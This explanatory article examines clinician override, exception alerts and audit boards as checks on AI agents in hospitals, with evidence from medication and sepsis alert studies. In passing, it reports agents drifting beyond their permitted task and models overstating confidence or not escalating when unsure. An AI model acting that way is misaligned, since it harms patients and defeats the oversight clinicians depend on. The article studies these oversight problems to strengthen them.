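# Clinician override, alerts on flagged cases and case audits as checks on AI agents in hospitals

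## The three controls and how they fit together

An AI agent in a hospital carries out steps of a task itself, such as messaging a patient or preparing an order, rather than only giving advice. Hospitals that let agents act in patient care rely on three human checks. A clinician can override the agent by rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends or does. The agent can send an exception alert to call a human to a case it has flagged as risky, unusual or uncertain. A case audit board, which meets at intervals, can review cases the agent has already handled and order changes.

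All three controls are easy to write into a policy, but a written policy is no evidence that anyone follows it. It is hard to find out how people use these controls in practice because there is little research on true AI agents. Ardic (2026) reviewed that research and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective testing in routine care. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from older alert software or outpatient clinics, and it doesn't always apply to AI agents in hospitals.

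### From advice to action

Hospital software has advised clinicians for decades. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe an early generation that ran on if-then rules, such as showing a warning if a doctor orders a drug the patient is allergic to, and later systems that turn patient data into predictions or risk scores. Both kinds produce one output and stop, and a person decides what to do about it. An agent instead breaks a goal into steps and uses other software to carry them out. It might search the electronic health record (the hospital's computer system for patient notes, results and orders) and then pick the next step based on what it finds.

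The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is adding a voice agent to the phone line that patients call to reach a triage nurse, who judges how urgent a problem is. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that all eight of the institute's locations in the state will get the agent, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26% and describes an agent that collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests. Oracle Health has an agent that listens during appointments and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging and prescriptions. The drafts then wait for the physician's approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. At Advocate Health,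 a US hospital system, agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and the messaging that prepares patients for treatment, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

HLTH also covers two "agents" at ECU Health that summarize patient records for transfer nurses and case managers. These barely count as agents in the sense above, because they produce text for a person to read. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States and found no shared definition of "agentic". It is therefore safer to ask what a given system does before a human reviews its work.

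Supervising a system that acts is a different job from checking an answer. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* points out that an agent's result may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of events, each comparable to a single chatbot reply, and that the user often never sees what was in them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centers, describes some of the ways agents go wrong. An agent can act on a record that was current an hour ago but no longer is. It can drift from its permitted task into a neighboring one, or pass a mistake to a second agent that treats it as fact. The chapter's most telling example is an agent that submits coverage requests to insurers, because its errors reach another organization's system before anyone at the hospital looks.

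### Where case-by-case approval ends

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI into five levels, A0 to A4, based on who has the authority to execute an action and whether a human authorizes it for the specific case. The names in the table are theirs, but the potassium task is an invented illustration.

| Level | Name | What the system does about low blood potassium | Does a clinician approve each case? |
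|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the potassium trend | There is no action to approve |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a supplement and a dose | The clinician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, ready to sign | Yes, before the order takes effect |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order itself, within preset limits | No |
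| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages potassium over days and adapts the plan | No |

Between A1 and A2, the software starts to prepare things that can take effect. At that point, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of the specific case. This is approval before release, in which nothing the AI prepares takes effect until a clinician accepts it. Case-by-case approval stops at what they call the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. Beyond it, someone has decided in advance that the agent may place potassium orders within certain limits, but nobody decides on an individual patient's order before it goes through.

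Each autonomy level applies to one action within one task, in the workflow where the hospital uses it, so a single product can have several levels. Oracle's order drafting appears to be A2. Duke's call sorting looks more like A3, because the agent seems to decide where a call goes before a nurse has heard it. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and think A1 or A2 may remain right for some work.

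Others have drawn the line in much the same place. A draft law that Utah posted in November 2026 separates systems that need a clinician's "affirmative decision" from systems that act before review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) use a four-level scale in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*. At the top level, a system drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, so the scale ends roughly where Liu and Liu's delegation begins.

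Little hospital AI has crossed this threshold, at least in clinical work. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) placed most commercial products at the lower two of its four levels in February. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, who conducted interviews from August to December 2025, concluded that systems sold as autonomous work under near-total human oversight. The handbook chapter, by contrast, describes the threshold as already breaking down in production. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agents that act alone mostly do administrative work. In November 2026, Amazon announced that its agents can now handle routine inbound patient calls independently, including scheduling and prescription requests (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). But on a cancer phone line, an administrative call can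 easily raise a clinical issue. Yesil notes that a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in a chemotherapy patient, and a caller may well mention one while asking to move an appointment.

The level also determines which of the three controls matters most. Up to A2, a clinician sees every case, so the override is the main check. From A3 on, no one sees a case unless something brings it to their attention, so oversight depends on the exception alert during the case and the board afterward. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* observes that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy.

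### Who acts, when, and on what information

The person who overrides is a doctor, nurse or pharmacist working on the case. At A2 this takes little effort, since the clinician declines to sign or edits the draft. At A3 someone has to notice the problem first, then halt or undo something already under way. The clinician relies on what the screen displays and on knowledge of the patient that isn't in the record. That knowledge is the main strength of the override, because it lets the clinician catch a dose that is wrong for this patient or a message that makes no sense given what the family said that morning. The override is weak against omissions, such as a test result the agent never retrieved, and against mistakes hidden in intermediate steps. One nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of a system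 that coordinates next steps, but still wanted to know what it had done.

The override also depends on the clinician's attention, which fades. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and researchers have tested this effect in trials with AI-written material. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that good performance makes the bias worse because a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will read the next one less carefully than the first. Someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is formally in charge but provides no useful oversight. The chapter recommends displaying the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action and allowing enough time for a real review. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that human review does the most good before an action that is serious or hard to reverse, and much less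 as a nominal last look.

With an exception alert, the software starts the exchange by sending a message while the case is still open, and a nurse or doctor responds using the message and the record. This becomes an escalation only if the human takes over and decides the case, so an unanswered alert doesn't count. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends setting thresholds for each task that define what an agent may do automatically, what needs a clinician's confirmation and what it must escalate. Alerts can catch any mistake that comes with a warning sign, such as missing data, contradictory findings or low confidence. They can't catch unflagged errors, which the system makes without calling a human because its confidence is high and the case looks ordinary. There is reason to expect such errors. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite tests in which high-performing models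 often overstated their confidence or failed to escalate to clinicians when uncertain.

Alerts can also fail because of alert fatigue, the tendency of people to ignore alerts after seeing many that did not matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how this happens in older medication software, where false alarms get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, so they miss the true warnings. A hospital can lower the threshold so that the agent flags more cases, but catching more problems this way takes more staff attention.

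The board comes last and does retrospective review, checking AI decisions after they have taken effect. Its members have logs, notes and, unlike anyone earlier in the chain, outcomes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for the log to record which agent opened which part of which patient's record, when, and what action followed. With this information, a board can find errors that nobody flagged and patterns that look harmless one case at a time, such as an agent serving one group of patients worse than another. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* recommends including bedside nurses, because they can spot data problems and workflow mismatches that a model's performance statistics do not show. A board cannot help the patient whose case it is reviewing if the harm is already done, and it sees only the cases it samples. For these reasons,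 the handbook chapter accepts after-the-fact review as the main human check only where staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve individually, and the exception alerts are good enough to catch unusual actions before they cause harm.

### An alert about a patient and an alert about the AI's own case

The word "alert" has two different meanings in this field. In one, software monitors a patient's vital signs or lab results and warns staff that the patient may be getting worse, as sepsis warnings do. In the other, an agent handling a case flags its own handling as doubtful and hands the case to a person. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose a design that needs such a handoff. The AI acts alone on a subset of cases and only supports clinicians on the rest, so the design depends on how well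 the system sorts the cases. Researchers measure that with what Ye and colleagues call risk-coverage curves, which show how fast the error rate climbs as the system answers a larger share of cases itself.

Hospitals have far more experience with alerts about patients, but most of those results don't carry over to alerts that an AI agent raises about its own cases. A patient alert is correct if the patient is deteriorating, whereas an agent's alert is correct if the agent was about to make a mistake, so accuracy at one is weak evidence of accuracy at the other. The two also fail differently. A sepsis model gives a second opinion on a patient whom nurses and doctors are already treating, so ordinary care continues if the model raises no alert. When an agent judges its own case, the misreading that produced the wrong action can also produce the high confidence that suppresses the alert, and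 at A3 the action then goes ahead. Staff probably respond to both kinds of alert in similar ways. Those who stop answering one pager after too many false alarms will likely do the same with another, though this is an inference and not a finding about agents.

### An invented example, worked through

In this invented example, a hospital uses an agent at level A3 to answer messages from patients who have recently gone home, book their follow-up visits and adjust standing instructions within set limits. The agent handles 1,000 cases a month and makes a serious error in 20 of them. Its trigger for exception alerts flags 16 of the 20 errors (80%) and 49 of the 980 sound cases (5%).

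| | Serious error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged to staff | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Staff get 65 alerts, of which 16 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, is therefore 16 divided by 65, or about 25%. This works reasonably well if staff stay alert, because they read 65 cases instead of 1,000 and can override the agent in all 16 flagged cases that need it. If alert fatigue leads them to dismiss 4 of those 16, the number of serious errors left uncorrected doubles from 4 to 8, even though the software performs exactly as before.

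A better agent makes this harder. Suppose the agent improves until it makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 cases, with the same trigger. Staff still get 16 real pages, but the false ones rise to 499, and the positive predictive value drops to about 3%. It drops because errors have become rare, while the trigger still raises false alarms on 5% of the many sound cases.

In the original month, 4 of the 935 cases that nobody flagged contain errors, and only the board can find them. If it draws 50 of those cases at random, the chance that all 50 are sound is (885/935) × (884/934) × (883/933) × (882/932), or about 0.80. The audit therefore has roughly a 20% chance of finding at least one of the four errors, assuming the reviewers recognize an error when they read it. For a 95% chance, the board would have to read nearly 500 cases, more than half of those unflagged.

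The most likely result, then, is a clean audit. The rule of three approximates the highest rate of harm consistent with that result. If reviewers see no harm in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% upper bound. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 50 clean cases the bound is 6%, or about 56 errors among the 935, so the board cannot tell this agent, with its 4 unflagged errors, from one with more than ten times as many. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, the board would need about 3,000 cases with no harm.

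A board would probably find more errors per hour of reading if it chose its cases, for example those in which the patient came back to the emergency department within a week. But the rule of three holds only for random samples, so the board would learn little from chosen cases about how common errors are overall. There is a case for auditing some chosen cases and some random ones. The 65 flagged cases are also worth a second reading, since errors that tired staff approved without proper checking would turn up there.

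### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians reject. Hospitals can count it easily, but they can't safely infer vigilance or annoyance from a high rate, or trust from a low one.

If the invented agent is moved back to A2, a clinician approves or rejects all 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer rejects only the 20 bad ones, for an override rate of 2%, but a reviewer who approves all the bad cases and rejects 20 sound ones has the same rate. A reviewer who approves everything has a rate of zero, but so does a perfect reviewer in a month when the agent makes no mistakes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests tracking the rate anyway and treating a value near zero as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. That seems a good reason to investigate, though a good agent should also produce a low rate.

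High override rates are just as ambiguous. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a conventional primary care alert, not an agent, that prompted doctors to treat high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they selected a reason saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those reasons sound medically reasonable, though selecting one from a list doesn't prove that anyone followed through. Sometimes the alert itself is at fault, and a doctor who dismisses it has done nothing wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, and that fires if they open the process before the pharmacist has finished.

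*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating an override with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, and advises managers to look also at response times, the reasons staff give and what happens to patients afterward. For an AI agent, the share of its errors that reviewers stopped and the share of its sound actions that they blocked would be far more useful than the raw override rate. A hospital can estimate these shares only by checking a sample of both the cases its clinicians accepted and those they rejected.

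## Overriding medication alerts

Clinicians have been overriding software longest in drug ordering, where a warning appears if a prescription looks risky. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, not AI agents. They also check orders that the doctor wrote, whereas an agent at level A2 drafts the order and the doctor checks it. A doctor who clicks through without reading will therefore have a high override rate for medication alerts but a low one for an agent's drafts, so high override rates for medication alerts are not evidence that doctors will overrule AI agents.

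### From the order to the patient

A doctor orders a drug on screen by choosing it and entering the dose, unit and schedule. The software checks the order against its rules and the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age, weight and kidney function. It shows an alert if a rule matches. For example, one rule might cover pairs of drugs that interact badly, and another might cover doses above a set limit.

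A soft stop is an alert the doctor can dismiss, sometimes only after choosing a reason from a list or typing one. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor changes it or gets someone else, such as a pharmacist, to agree. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

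The order then goes to a pharmacist, who may see alerts too. Once the pharmacist approves it, the pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse scans its barcode at the bedside. Some orders skip the pharmacist. AHRQ PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors* (2020), an entry on the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's patient safety site, describes a pediatric emergency department where staff placed over 46,000 medication orders in 12 months, and about 32,000 bypassed the pharmacist through an automatic verification function.

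Override rates also leave out mistakes that trigger no alert because nobody wrote a rule for them. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent reported that the system accepts dangerously high doses for newborns. Another had reactivated a paused order for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, that a junior colleague had mistakenly set at 2 mg, and wrote that a warning would have been very helpful.

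### How often doctors override

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Poly and colleagues, who searched the literature up to early 2019, found a similar range of 46.2% to 96.2%. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives nearly the same two ranges. All 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review were observational. Such studies can count overrides, but they are poor at showing what would have happened to patients if clinicians had followed the alerts.

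Recent figures vary just as much. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates can exceed 90%. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers 2020 to 2024, doctors overrode only 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The alerts were about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. The override rate hardly changed over the five years, so there is no sign that doctors tired of this alert.

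That 37% combines two very different rates. Doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) when there was no such record. They seem to have treated past use as evidence of safety. Override rates also differed by specialty, at 52% in family and internal medicine and 4% in emergency care.

How a hospital configures its alerts probably matters too. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* covers pumps that deliver drugs into a vein and have their own soft and hard dose limits. Hospitals that used these limits about equally often still had very different alert and override rates.

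The number of overrides depends on how an override is defined. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts one if the doctor leaves the order unchanged when the alert appears or enters an identical order within 48 hours. The researchers had earlier counted only the first case, but they noticed that many doctors who gave way to an alert later entered the same prescription again. A hospital that logs only the first response to an alert would record those doctors as having complied.

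### Which overrides were right

To judge whether an override was appropriate, reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, read the patient's chart and compare the doctor's reason with criteria drawn from guidelines. The table shows five studies from Poly and colleagues' review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers thought inappropriate.

| Setting and dates | Design | Alerts about | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
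|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, late 2000 | Observational | Allergies, interactions | About 91% | 63.5% | 333 |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Cross-sectional | Doses in kidney disease | 78.2% | 29.4% | 552 |
| Academic medical center, 2012 | Observational | Drugs off the hospital's preferred list | About 61% | 82.8% | 105 |
| Academic medical center, late 2013 | Observational | Doses, kidney function, duplicates, interactions | 96.2% | 84.5% | 149 |
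| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | Prospective | Doses | 93.0% | 88.8% | 104 |

Doctors in the intensive care unit overrode 93% of alerts, and reviewers judged nearly nine out of ten of those overrides appropriate. The outpatient doctors had a lower override rate but more than five times as many inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts. Judging the two groups by override rate alone would wrongly make the intensive care doctors look worse.

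Whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a study of one hospital's inpatients in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Almost all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. That hospital used an old, homegrown ordering system, but outpatient doctors in the Boston area showed a similar pattern. They overrode 52% of more than 157,000 alerts, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers of the Boston data agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides, but with only 12% of those for kidney function and 12% for drug interactions. If the reviewed overrides were typical, the Boston doctors dismissed roughly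 38,000 alerts that they should have followed.

Whether an override counts as "appropriate" is less certain than these percentages suggest. Reviewers within a study agree closely, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.97. But in two prospective intensive care studies, both from 2016 or shortly after, reviewers judged 82% of interaction alert overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. The alerts or the criteria may have differed, so it would be unwise to rank hospitals on such figures without checking both.

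*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* sampled accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, so its reviewers could also identify cases where a doctor dropped a sound order because of a bad alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) assessed separately whether the alert should have appeared and whether the override was appropriate.

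An inappropriate override doesn't always hurt anyone, and only 5 of the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked at adverse drug effects. The review lists these as increased after inappropriate overrides in all five, but doesn't give the size of the increase. A study of 4,581 visits to a Denver emergency department found no missed adverse events even though doctors overrode 96% of opioid alerts, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. Of 4,692 responses to alerts, 38 may have averted an adverse event, or one for every 123 alerts. If each alert took ten seconds, doctors would spend about 20 minutes per event averted. That seems worthwhile, but the alert fatigue caused by the other 122 alerts is probably a bigger burden than the time.

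### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic after a doctor and a pharmacist had both dismissed alerts. The correct dose was one tablet. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine there, made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. UCSF published his description of the error in *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). Wachter puts the number of tablets at 39. Two summaries of his book put it at 38½: Salber's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* and Skeptical Scalpel's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a surgeon's blog post that also lists the findings of the root cause analysis.

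The boy had come in for a colonoscopy, and the antibiotic was Septra. According to Salber, the error began when the pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor still in training, to change her order so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the total dose in milligrams, but the system defaulted to the unit last used, milligrams per kilogram, and multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight. One tablet contained the full 160 mg dose, so the order came to one tablet per kilogram. The total of 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg. Wachter says in Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015) that the unit should be as obvious on the screen as whether the caps lock key is on.

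The resident dismissed a medication alert, and she had reason not to take alerts seriously. According to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off. Her colleagues had also advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). Wachter told WHYY, in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, presumably across the whole hospital rather than per doctor.

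The pharmacist should have been a strong second check. According to *The Pharmacist*, another chapter of the book, he had to sign off on every pediatric medication order before it could go to a nurse. He got an alert too and dismissed it. The root cause analysis described his satellite pharmacy as too busy and prone to distractions. He had also just asked for this order to be corrected, and may well have expected the new version to be right.

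A robot then counted out the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring 39 pills for a single dose might have stopped to ask.

The nurse did find the order odd. She was working on an unfamiliar floor and had been at the hospital for ten months. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered if the boy was in a research program. According to Salber, the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. The nurse also reasoned that the order had already passed a doctor, a pharmacist and the robot. She scanned the barcode, and the screen confirmed the dose as 39 tablets. Hours later the boy had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He spent a week in intensive care and recovered.

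Of all these checks, only the two alerts compared the dose with a safe range. The robot and the barcode scanner worked from the order, so they repeated its error. The nurse was the last person who could have questioned the dose, and she took the earlier steps as evidence that someone already had. Another check against the order would have made her more confident without making the boy safer. The same could happen with an AI agent whose work passes through several reviewers, if each assumes that the one before checked it properly.

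The overdose is a single case, and Wachter chose it because it was remarkable, so it can't show how often checks fail together. AHRQ PSNet describes a similar case, in which a resident overrode an alert about a much too high dose of phenytoin, a drug for seizures. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert as well, and a community pharmacy did not question the prescription of 500 mg three times a day. The patient had temporary symptoms of poisoning. Afterward the hospital changed the default schedule for phenytoin from three times a day to once a day, which removes the cause of the error without adding another warning.

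### Fewer alerts and better-chosen ones

The usual advice is to interrupt doctors less. *Alert Fatigue* recommends removing alerts of little clinical consequence, sorting the rest into tiers by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt. It also suggests using more of the patient's record, so that a warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys appears only for patients at high risk. A program in the US Veterans Affairs health system combined these ideas with training for primary care doctors, and alerts fell by a small but meaningful amount. Fewer alerts doesn't necessarily mean that patients came to less harm.

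The reviews of whether overrides were appropriate help in choosing which alerts to cut. Poly and colleagues name duplicate-drug, allergy and preferred-list alerts as the first candidates, since doctors were so often right to dismiss them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* picks out false alarms by using evidence in the record that the patient has tolerated the drug. Some alerts need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one meant for hospital admissions that also fires when an outpatient clinician opens the patient's record.

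Alerts designed to be less disruptive can still be numerous. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covers a records system designed to interrupt as little as possible, yet its 993 doctors set off about 2.7 million alerts during the study, or roughly 2,700 each. Developers are also reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without one, according to a 2016 commentary cited in *Alert Fatigue*.

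### Hard stops and the harm they can do

Some hospitals make an alert harder to dismiss without blocking the order. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese university hospital where doctors need a password to override an interaction alert. The pediatric system in *Using a computerized provider order entry system* requires a doctor who enters an out-of-range dose to retype the exact figure. Its designers preferred this to a reason field because a doctor can have a good reason to exceed the range and still mistype the number. Retyping suits typing errors, but it might not have helped in San Francisco, where the resident meant to type 160 and would have typed it again. It might have helped there if the system had made her enter the total dose, which was more than 6,000 mg.

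A hard stop would probably have worked there. The Australian Institute of Health Innovation describes almost the same mistake with the antibiotic metronidazole. A prescriber wanted to give a 40 kg child 400 mg, typed 400 into a field measured in milligrams per kilogram, and produced an order for 16,000 mg. The system had a fixed limit of 2,000 mg and rejected the order.

But a hard stop can block treatment that a patient needs. *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*, a newspaper column by The People's Pharmacy, describes a study of nearly 2,000 prescribers that tried to prevent a dangerous combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that the San Francisco patient received. Doctors had to stop and check with a pharmacist, and some patients went without crucial medication for up to three days because the prescriber got distracted. The column concludes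 that hospitals should use such alerts very sparingly.

The two hard stops differ in how often the blocked order could be right. Hardly any child needs 16,000 mg of metronidazole, but a patient on warfarin may have an infection for which this antibiotic is the best choice. It seems reasonable to keep absolute limits for orders that are almost never correct, and to use a hard stop elsewhere only if a pharmacist can answer within minutes. Hospitals could look for candidates for hard stops in their own data. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) describes a method that combines prescribing alerts with records of what nurses gave, so it can find overdoses that reached the patient.

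### Machine-learning filters

Rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated, and *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* points out that rules for children are hard to write because drug labels often lack pediatric doses. It tests unsupervised machine learning, which looks for unusual doses without needing labeled errors to learn from. Almost any method of this kind should flag an order for 38 times the normal dose, but a doctor who has dismissed alerts all day might not read the warning.

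*Learning from Disagreement* proposes training clinical AI on doctors' overrides. But many overrides are mistakes, and in the Boston clinics, reviewers agreed with only 12% of the overrides of kidney alerts. A filter trained on unreviewed overrides would learn to hide warnings that doctors were wrong to dismiss. Training on overrides that experts had reviewed would be safer but would take far more work.

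Evidence from live use is scarce for AI tools that make predictions about patients, as it is for AI agents. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of these predictive tools. Only 24% of the studies deployed the tool prospectively, and 64% reported only technical performance, with no data on how the tool fitted into clinicians' work.

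## Sepsis alerts and whether nurses may refuse them

Doctors have the authority to dismiss a medication alert, even when that is a poor decision. Nurses are often less free, because an alert can reach them as an instruction from a senior colleague. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where Adam Hart has been a nurse for 14 years. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to get her into a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

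When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter under her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were working poorly. He warned that the usual large volume of fluid could fill her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

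This is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. That was formally true here, since the flag was advice, level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, and a clinician still had to decide how to respond. But the charge nurse treated the alert as decisive, and Hart could act on his own judgment only by defying a colleague who was directing his work.

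### From a score to an instruction

Sepsis models look for patterns that busy staff can miss. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm might sound only at 125, but a model can track the rise and connect it with a borderline fever and a previous wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

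The best-known sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. It combines age, diagnoses, lab results, vital signs, medications and nursing assessments into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each hospital therefore has to choose an alert threshold, long before a given patient arrives.

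A hospital can then attach a protocol to the alert, with steps such as taking blood tests and starting fluids and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. US hospitals must also report on their sepsis care under a federal quality measure, which probably makes managers less tolerant of exceptions.

Finally, someone applies the protocol to a patient, as the charge nurse did at St. Rose. Some information about the model's uncertainty is lost at each stage. The model produces an estimate, the threshold turns it into a yes or no, and the protocol turns the yes into a list of tasks, such as starting fluids, that doesn't show how unsure the model was.

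The St. Rose alert may have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis. The woman could have had sepsis and still been a bad candidate for a large volume of fluid, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have prevented the argument. His refusal probably wouldn't show up in an override rate, since he rejected a spoken instruction and didn't dismiss anything on a screen.

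### How often Epic's alerts are right

The freedom to refuse matters more if alerts are often wrong, and Epic's have been. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the model. According to Dutta and colleagues' summary, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, compared with 50% for random guessing. Scientific American does not identify the software at St. Rose, so these figures may not apply there.

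Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first model. The lowest figure comes from a test that counted only predictions made before treatment began. The first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, and staff would learn little from the resulting alert.

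Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found the model improved outcomes, and that its second version performs better. The evidence for the first claim is thin. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's model that showed a potential improvement in outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alert went live. But the researchers compared the periods before and after the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes. A campaign about sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die before the campaign. If staff then also count 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, the death rate drops from 20% to 14% even if no lives are saved.

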